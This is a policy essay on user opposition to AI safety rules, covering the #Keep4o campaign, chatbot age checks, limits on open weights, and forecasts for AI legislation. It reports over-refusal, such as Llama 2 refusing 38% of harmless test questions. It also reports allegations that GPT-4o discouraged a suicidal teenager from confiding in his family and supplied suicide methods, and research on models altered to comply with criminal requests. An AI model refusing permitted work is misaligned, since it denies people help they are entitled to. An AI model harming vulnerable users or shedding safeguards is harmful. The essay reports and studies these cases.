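These percentages are provisional. Wu has reported only interim checks, in which one human reader and the AI models agreed moderately well on the labels for reasons in 200 posts. Nobody has yet checked the labels for subjects or demands in the same way, and the figures on safety changes are based on those labels.

Wu may also be close to the campaign. The May case file reports an analysis of exactly 61,846 posts over the same eight months, but Wu's paper didn't appear until August. The case file found an identifiable main subject in 41,085 posts, while Wu's paper found one in 44,334. The number of posts citing a trusted relationship rose from 4,951 in the case file to 8,403 in the paper, but their share of the posts that gave a reason only rose from 36% to 37%. The broad proportions therefore seem more reliable than the counts. An author who sympathises with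 a movement can still count its posts fairly, but an independent team should repeat the work.

Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users agreed with the protesters, because both sampled a hashtag that the campaign's supporters had created. They are better evidence of what the campaign wanted. The campaign does well on the four tests of independence from industry, because its members used the product, wrote their own demands and fought the company that sold it, and restoring GPT-4o would not have helped any rival.

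Users also organise over changes unrelated to safety. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire an older voice feature, and a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), called for the old voices to remain alongside the new feature. Some of the anger about GPT-4o would probably have arisen even without concerns about the model's safety.

### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

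Refusals affect many more people than the loss of one model, but nobody has built a movement like #Keep4o around them. Researchers have studied refusals mainly through sets of test questions.

Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote an early and influential test set, *XSTest*, with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 dangerous ones. Without the dangerous questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright. Justin Cui and colleagues (2024) used AI to produce a much larger set, *OR-Bench*, with 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They found that models rejecting more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

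Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such relation among the 21 open-weight models they tested, so the trade-off may depend on which models and questions researchers choose. If the trade-off is not fixed, a company can reduce needless refusals without making its model more dangerous.

Test sets exaggerate how often an ordinary person meets a refusal, because they focus on the hardest cases. Companies can measure refusals in real traffic. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that an improved version of the classifiers that screen for help with weapons such as pathogens refused about 0.05% of its traffic, or one request in 2,000. At that rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000. A virologist will run into such a filter far more often than someone planning a holiday. Filters for computer attacks can have a wider margin, as Anthropic acknowledged for Fable 5.1.

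### What people think of a refusal

Stefan Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Preferences*, examined nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and choose the better answer. He trained a program to distinguish ethical refusals from those where the model lacked the ability or the information. Visitors preferred an ethical refusal only about a quarter as often as a normal answer.

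People penalised refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one about something illegal, and when the refusal was longer and dealt with the actual question. Pasch also had AI models judge the same kind of comparison, and the models penalised refusals much less than people did. A developer who relies on AI judges could therefore underestimate how much a new safety rule will annoy its customers.

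Arena visitors are volunteers, and some try to provoke the models. They judge only whether an answer pleased them. Someone who asks how to stalk a former partner will dislike a refusal, but the ratings don't reflect the former partner's interests. Pasch's result therefore measures the downside of refusals for the person asking, but not their benefit to others.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to lower that cost by having 480 people rate 3,840 pairs of questions and responses. The person's reason for asking made almost no difference to the ratings. People reacted best to refusals that gave general information without details someone could act on, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Models rarely responded this way unprompted. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in August 2025, training GPT-5 to give the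 most helpful answer it safely can rather than simply answer or refuse. Complaints evidently continued, since the company was still promising in its January 2026 announcement to fix "unnecessary refusals" and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

### Models that refuse less

People who tire of refusals can switch to another model, which may explain why they seldom organise. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 published versions of open-weight models altered to refuse less. He tested 20 of them on requests for content such as criminal instructions and election disinformation. They complied with 80% of requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered models. A small number of publishers accounted for most of the downloads.

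The number of altered models shows that people want them, but not why. A novelist writing about a murder, a patient who wants blunt medical information and a fraudster might all download the same file. Still, these models limit what any provider's rules can achieve, because the users most determined to avoid the rules can switch to them. Users who stay with the main chatbots are protected by the rules but also irritated by them.

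### Adult content and age checks

In October 2025 Altman announced that from December ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, noted that OpenAI was already under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The feature did not launch in December. The January announcement still promised a version for over-18s and reported that OpenAI had begun predicting users' ages in most countries. By September 2026, after repeated delays, the company had no launch date, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The #Keep4o campaign accused OpenAI of making the promise to keep subscribers over the holidays. Difficulty telling adults from children could also explain the delays.

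Users who want fewer restrictions have to accept an age check, because a company can relax a rule for adults only if it knows which users are adults. OpenAI estimates age from how people use their accounts, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager can submit a selfie to correct the error. A person who wanted both privacy and freedom would have to give up some of one for the other.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had attracted users partly by refusing less than its rivals. Around the end of 2025, people used it to turn ordinary photographs into sexualised pictures of real women and some children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and in January 2026 xAI first limited the image tool to paying customers and then blocked edits that undressed real people.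 The argument that adults may choose their own risks might justify erotic fiction for an adult reader, but it could not justify these pictures, because the women in them had not chosen any risk.

OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT on August 18, 2026. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that it tightens the limits on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, and bars the chatbot from suggesting it has feelings for the user. Elgan argues that OpenAI has thereby admitted that it could protect adults the same way and has decided not to. A defender of user autonomy would reply that adults should be treated differently from children. Mill confined his principle to adults for the same reason.

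The limits for teenagers do not yet work well. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the new version in October, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, adds that safeguards OpenAI had promised were not working. Parents who supported the teenage version therefore have a complaint about OpenAI too.

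### The families and the lawsuits

Bereaved parents are the best-known advocates of stricter chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to one of Character.AI's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

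Matthew and Maria Raine brought the suit that preceded OpenAI's routing plan. Their son Adam died in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. They allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI had earlier told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but replaced that rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going before it launched GPT-4o. If they are right, OpenAI's decision to loosen the refusal rule contributed to Adam's death.

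OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, bringing the total in the OECD's database to eight.

Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is, because lawyers choose the most shocking cases. But most people whom a safety rule would protect don't know they are among them, and these families do. They can name a child, produce the conversations and testify, as Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia did before a Senate committee in 2025. Courts can also order a company to hand over its internal documents, which is harder to ignore than an angry hashtag.

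### What clinicians have measured

OpenAI asked more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors to help improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a comparison by clinicians of an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. It found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where the user seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

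This is the best available evidence that GPT-4o was worse for vulnerable people, but it has limits. OpenAI defined what counted as a desirable answer and chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. Two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The reported reductions in failures are also relative. If GPT-4o had failed in 50 of 100 such conversations, a 42% reduction would leave GPT-5 failing in 29, so replacing the model would have reduced the danger but not removed it.

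OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million people. The same share show explicit signs of suicidal planning. This does not mean ChatGPT made them suicidal, since about one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year and any product with this many users will hear from many people in danger. The quality of its answers to them therefore matters a great deal.

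It is harder to tell whether heavy use causes dependence. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to a type of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend on it. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and heavy use may also make people lonelier.

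By contrast, respondents to the campaign's survey reported mostly benefits. Of the 604 respondents, 75% said their human relationships had improved while they used GPT-4o, and only 1% said their social lives had worsened. Nearly half of those using it as an accessibility aid said their therapist viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view. The survey had no comparison group, relied on respondents' memories, and drew on people who wanted the model back. It also probably missed people who had died or whom GPT-4o had drawn into a delusion. Still, more than 1,300 people have written accounts for the campaign's archive of how the model helped them, and it very likely did help some of them, since it gave patient replies at any hour.

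The campaign has asked for a "safety waiver" that would exempt adults who accept the risk from the router. Mill would probably have allowed one, on the grounds that a warned adult is the best judge of whether the comfort is worth the danger. Conly would object that a person developing a delusion does not know the warning applies to them and so may sign the waiver. Age checks would not resolve this, because three of the four people whose deaths are the subject of the November 2025 suits were adults.

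## How might user coalitions shape rules for AI?

The #Keep4o campaign fought rules written by companies, but legislators are now writing rules for AI too. American states introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). No large user campaign has yet formed against an AI law, so any forecast must rely mostly on fights over other products.

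### Ten fights and six conditions

This table rates each fight on six conditions that might have decided it. The ratings are judgements, and a trauma surgeon would rate some conditions differently from a motorcyclist.

| Fight | Daily burden on users | Harm to others | Proof that the rule works | Industry's side | Legal anchor | Membership group | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
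| Seat-belt interlock | High | Low | Good at first | Ford promoted it to avoid air bags | None | None | Won |
| Seat-belt laws | Low | Low | Good | For the rule | None | None | Mostly lost |
| Helmet laws | High | Low | Strong | Little at stake | Weak | ABATE | Won in most states |
| Drunk-driver detection | None yet | High | Little | Mostly accepts it | None | None | Lost most votes, but no rule yet |
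| Smith & Wesson deal and smart guns | None yet | High | Little | Mostly against the deal | Second Amendment | NRA and rivals | Won |
| Gun-blocking 3D printers | None yet | High | Little | Split | Untested | EFF, gun groups | Lost votes, won amendments |
| Clipper chip | Low | High | Flawed | Split | Weak | CPSR, EFF | Won |
| EU message scanning | Low | High | Good for known images | Split | Privacy rights | Digital-rights groups | Won on encrypted messages only |
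| Supplement limits | High for regular users | Low | Little | Against the rule | A few court wins | Citizens for Health | Won |
| GPT-4o's removal | High for devoted users | Low | Some | The company imposed it | None | Loose online community | Won, then lost |

Users clearly won five of these fights, over interlocks, helmets, guns, Clipper and supplements. They had a membership group in four of them. Drivers defeated the interlock without one in 1974 because nearly everybody drove and most people hated it. Opponents of belt laws and drunk-driver detection, who had no membership group and no burden that most people felt, did badly.

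The outcome also tends to match what industry wanted. Carmakers lobbied for seat belt laws, and most states passed them, whereas most gun makers opposed the Smith & Wesson agreement and the vitamin industry paid for much of the supplement campaign. The seat belt interlock fits this pattern only loosely.

The heavy daily burden of rules on interlocks, helmets and supplements helps explain why users defeated them. It doesn't explain the disputes over guns or the Clipper chip, in which gun owners and programmers fought rules that had hardly affected them. They feared these rules would lead to broader ones, such as a ban on ordinary handguns or on all other encryption.

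Evidence that a rule works seems to matter least when legislators vote. Helmet laws have the best evidence in the table, yet most states repealed or weakened them. New York and California voted for gun-blocking printers with almost no evidence that the blocking works. Evidence matters later, when officials have to turn a statute into a working standard. A lack of evidence has held up the drunk-driver rule since 2024 and could delay both printer laws for years.

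Ten fights are too few to establish a general law. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. The conditions also overlap, because people with a heavy burden are more likely to form clubs, and the fights aren't fully independent, because EFF appears in several of them.

These are also the fights that people remember. American law has required child-resistant caps on most prescription medicines since the 1970s. They annoy people every day, but no movement comparable to ABATE has tried to abolish them. Adding more rules like this to the table would probably make daily burden look less important.

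### Where AI differs

A motorcyclist without a helmet mostly endangers himself, but someone with an AI model that can help make a pathogen could endanger millions of strangers. If that danger is real, a coalition can't defend access to such a model by arguing that adults may take their own risks. That argument still works for an adult who talks to an AI companion, so the same coalition may have a strong case against one AI rule and a weak case against another.

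Legislators could reverse most of their earlier mistakes. California adopted a helmet law after decades without one, and motorcycle deaths fell the next year. Nobody can take back published weights, so a limit that comes a year late will miss every model whose weights were published in the meantime. Legislators can lift a needless limit, though users will have lost time and some developers may have given up. Delay therefore does more harm with AI if the danger is large.

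Defenders of AI limits will also struggle to find the kind of proof that helmet researchers got by comparing deaths before and after repeals. Nobody wants to lift AI limits to see whether engineered diseases kill more people.

A national rule on AI is weaker when people can get models from abroad. An imported car has to meet American standards before a dealer can sell it, but users can simply download a Chinese AI model. Opponents of a limit on AI can argue, as they did over encryption, that it would bind only people who obey the law, and American developers can complain that it helps their foreign rivals.

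AI users are numerous but hardly organised. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. That is roughly 70 million daily users. They have no equivalent of the NRA, and a student and an accountant who both use ChatGPT may never think they have anything in common.

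In this they resemble the drivers of 1974, who didn't need an organization to protest once seat-belt interlocks kept their cars from starting. A rule that irritated tens of millions of people in the same week could set off a similar revolt, but hobbyists would have to fight alone against a rule that only they noticed.

### What people want from AI rules, and how much

Most Americans want more control over AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight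 in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Many people who use AI share these worries. If 72% of adults have used AI and 64% think it is developing too fast, at least 36% of adults, or half of all users, must be in both groups. This overlap is approximate because the two figures come from different surveys, but a coalition that claimed to speak for AI users in general would be wrong about many of them.

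How strongly people hold these views is less clear. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 40% called AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. But people can easily call an issue urgent when a pollster raises it, even if they don't feel strongly about it.

Gallup (2026) asks people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any answers. From January to July 2026, no more than 1% named technology in any month. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so some people worried about it may be counted under jobs. A low figure also does not rule out political influence. Guns were named just as rarely, yet gun owners have won many political fights. A small group that votes on one issue barely registers in a national sample.

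In a post-election poll by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. Both findings can be true if Buchanan asked for a single reason and the exit poll let voters choose several issues. Buchanan's respondents also ranked AI companies and data centres with health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

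Votes are better evidence than polls. Mills reports that opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. This fits Olson's point that a majority does best when it only has to vote. The results are weaker evidence about safety mandates, because people were voting on buildings near their homes, not on what a chatbot may say.

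Politicians may not feel much pressure from voters on AI yet. In an April 2026 survey, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A small organised group may find it easier to win over legislators while the parties' positions are unsettled.

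If the 64% who think AI is moving too fast all supported some rule, and the 8% who think it is too slow all opposed it, the opponents would have to be more than eight times as likely to base their vote on it to outvote the supporters. Gun owners and riders have sometimes been that motivated, but there is no sign yet that opponents of AI rules are. Opinion on an actual rule would also divide differently, and these polls don't measure views on open weights or refusals.

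The predictions for the next three rules are inferences from these polls and the earlier fights.

### Limits on publishing open weights

Companies would be the first to organise against a limit on publishing capable models, using the arguments about cost and competition from their open letter of July 2026. Researchers, digital-rights groups and people who run models at home would add arguments about privacy and about not depending on a few large firms.

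Ordinary businesses could be valuable allies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 86% of business owners and executives agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. Some might be satisfied by a good contract with a closed provider, so the figure overstates support for open weights.

The record suggests that a broad limit would fail and a narrow one could pass. Most of the industry would fight a general licensing requirement for open models, and users would oppose it on grounds of liberty. A test for biological danger would constrain only a few developers. Some leading companies already support testing, and most home users would never notice if a model failed the test. They would be in a similar position to drivers in the air bag dispute, which was mainly between the government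 and manufacturers.

This prediction would be wrong if Congress passed a general licensing scheme over the industry's objections, or if a narrow biological test provoked a mass campaign by home users. An attack that investigators traced to an open model could also prove it wrong, because the victims' families could then organise, as the families of people killed by drunk drivers did through MADD.

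### Age and identity checks for chatbots

Legislators have gone furthest with age checks. At the end of April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 for the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to verify its users' ages, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Senator Hawley's office said in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. The House passed its own online-safety package in June. A Senate committee then advanced rival bills, and several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

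At the state level, California passed laws in September that extend age checks to chatbots, according to *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (McConvey, 2026). New York's legislature passed a bill that would stop chatbots from simulating human relationships with minors or encouraging them to keep conversations secret. More than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it.

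Digital-rights groups would lead the opposition. EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating* argues that every method links people's offline identity to what they do online, creating data that can be leaked or stolen. In September 2026 it emerged that hackers had had a live feed from an identity-checking company, with 153 million scans of driving licences (Masnick 2026). That is strong evidence against making people upload documents, but weaker evidence against systems that never collect them.

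Some opponents object on behalf of families. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, says the bill would in effect keep children off chatbots and leave parents no say. The Business Council of New York State called the definition of a chatbot in that state's bill overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

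A dispute over operating systems in California shows how such a coalition might fare. In 2025 the state passed AB 1043, which requires operating systems to ask for a user's age and tell apps which of four age brackets the user is in. Google and Meta supported it, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. The bill passed easily, and the technology press started asking what counted as an operating system only afterwards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

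The question mattered to users of Linux, a free operating system that anyone can copy and modify and that is often maintained by volunteers. The 2025 law threatened penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child. After what EFF called "public outrage", the law's author, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, exempted open-source systems in an amending bill, AB 1856. Legislators also dropped a plan to make browsers and websites collect ages. EFF then ended its opposition to the amending bill, though it still considers the 2025 law unconstitutional. Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reports that both chambers passed the amending bill in August 2026 with no votes against it.

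The users changed who must comply but did not stop the age signal. Some may still be covered. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* reported worries about SteamOS, a Linux-based gaming system that includes a commercial shop.

The same pattern would probably hold for chatbots, with legislatures passing age checks and opponents narrowing them. The families are organised, the harm falls on children, and most adults would have to prove their age only once. The constitutional argument against age checks is also weaker than it was, because in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. But chatbots also answer questions about homework and illness, so a court might treat checks on them more strictly.

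The burden would be heavier for adults whom an age check mistook for children. If an age-estimation system wrongly classified 1% of 70 million daily users as minors, it would restrict 700,000 adults until they proved their age.

The prediction would be wrong if a legislature repealed a chatbot age check because adults complained, or if none of the laws were narrowed despite organised protest. If adults moved to models without age checks instead, there would be little protest, and Hirschman's account of exit would explain this better than contentment with the laws would.

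### Required refusals in models run at home

A government could require developers to build refusals that users cannot remove, or require the programs that run models to block dangerous requests. Either rule would put a device lock on a person's own computer. Nobody yet knows how to make an open-weight model's refusals permanent, so the first rule could amount to a ban on publishing such models. The second would require software to inspect every request, as the printer laws require for every design.

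The hobbyists would have reason to organise and would quickly find allies. EFF and other digital-rights groups already object to software that inspects print jobs or private messages. Companies that make tools for running models would face the legal duty. Novelists and security researchers could describe legitimate requests that a filter might block. The coalition would say that the rule put everyone under surveillance but barely slowed criminals, who could keep using old copies and the thousands of altered models already available.

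A coalition of AI users might have a better legal case than the printer owners. A printer's blocking software mainly controls a machine, but a law requiring a model to withhold certain words looks more like censorship. Defenders of the law could answer that instructions for making a weapon are a dangerous service, not an opinion. Courts have not settled the question.

The printer laws suggest that a legislature alarmed by a particular danger might pass such a rule by a wide margin. The Linux dispute suggests that it would then exempt open-source tools or wait for a technical standard. Most home models depend on open-source tools, so the exemption would leave the rule with little effect. A version that did inspect private conversations would probably fail, as plans to scan encrypted messages have so far.

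This is the least certain of the three predictions, because home users have never had to fight such a rule. It would be wrong if a state enforced one against open-source tools for two years without granting an exemption, or if few hobbyists objected, for example because the required refusals covered only mass-casualty weapons and rarely interrupted anyone.

### Writing rules that draw less opposition

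**Burdens on makers.** People resent a rule less when the manufacturer does the work out of their sight. In the 1978 survey, drivers preferred automatic crash protection to rules that forced them to buckle up. Testing an AI model before release is also work that users don't see. But a duty on the maker can still burden the user, as the seat-belt interlock did. New York's bill regulates how chatbots behave towards minors, but companies have to know which users are minors, so the attorney general would write rules for determining users' ages.

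Narrowing a rule's scope can end some opposition, and California's open-source exemption is the clearest recent example. It leaves a gap, since a teenager can install Linux. Legislators have to decide whether the exemption covers enough people to defeat the rule's purpose. It probably doesn't for age signals, but a single exempt copy could be enough to defeat a limit on dangerous models.

A law could require companies to publish how often their AI filters block harmless requests, with an outside body checking the figure. This would strengthen users' complaints if such mistakes were common and weaken them if they were rare. Companies should also have to publish how many dangerous requests get through, because otherwise they could improve the first figure just by weakening the filter.

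**Appeals.** Neither printer law lets a user appeal a wrong refusal. An appeal process for chatbots would cost money, but not a prohibitive amount. If a very large service refused 500,000 requests a day, users appealed 1% of those refusals and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each appeal, the company would need roughly 100 full-time reviewers. People asking about dangerous subjects might have to identify themselves, so appeals would help a virologist with a university address more than someone who values anonymity.

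**Adult options.** Patients who struggle with child-resistant caps can ask the pharmacist for ordinary ones, which may be why nobody campaigns against the caps. A similar option would suit paternalistic rules, such as limits on companion chatbots, if the company can tell adults from children. Florida's experience suggests that this may be difficult. After the state exempted older riders from its helmet law, deaths rose among the young riders it still covered. An adult option makes no sense for rules against third-party harm, since the people who could be harmed haven't agreed to the risk.

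Supporters of a rule with an expiry date must show results to get it renewed, and opponents may fight it less hard because it will end. The drawback is that the rule can lapse, as Europe's temporary law on message scanning has done twice. Companies could resume scanning after each gap, but a lapse in a limit on open weights could allow releases that nobody could reverse. It would be safer to keep such a limit in force and set a fixed date to review it.

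Most of these choices make a rule weaker or more expensive, so they are worth making mainly where opposition is likely to block the rule or make it ineffective. Tests of open-weight models for biological danger may need few of them, while age checks need several.

### Does opposition improve rules or delay them?

Opponents often know the product better than the people writing the rule. Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip that the government's engineers and reviewers had missed. California's legislators passed a law on operating systems before asking whom it covered, and Linux users found the problem within months. Opposition can also make a rule last. British legislators argued about helmets and seat belts for years before requiring them, and neither law was later scrapped, as the American seat-belt interlock rule was.

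Users can also see costs that officials have no reason to count, such as a blocked pipe fitting or an AI companion whose personality changes overnight. If nobody affected by a rule complains, a regulator who fears blame for a disaster will tend to make it too strict.

The argument against such opposition is that people are hurt when it succeeds. Researchers estimated that Florida's old helmet law would have prevented 117 deaths in two years. The burden of proof that the supplement campaign won helped delay the ban on ephedra. The people who die can't write to legislators, so the harm caused by delay is easy to ignore.

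Delay could be worse for AI. California's printer ban may not start until about 2031, five years after the governor signed the law. An AI rule with the same delay would take effect after developers had published several more generations of models, which could not be recalled. A good amendment that takes three years to negotiate might therefore protect people less than a clumsy rule that starts now and changes later. But a clumsy rule that provokes a revolt can set safety back for longer, as happened when the repeal of the seat-belt interlock also limited seat-belt buzzers until 2012.

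An opponent's response to concessions can help legislators judge whether further amendments would win its support. EFF stopped opposing AB 1856 after the concessions on open-source systems and browsers, but the NRA's lobbying arm still wanted a veto of the amended printer bill because it objected to the bill's purpose. More amendments might have won over hobbyists but would not have won over the NRA.
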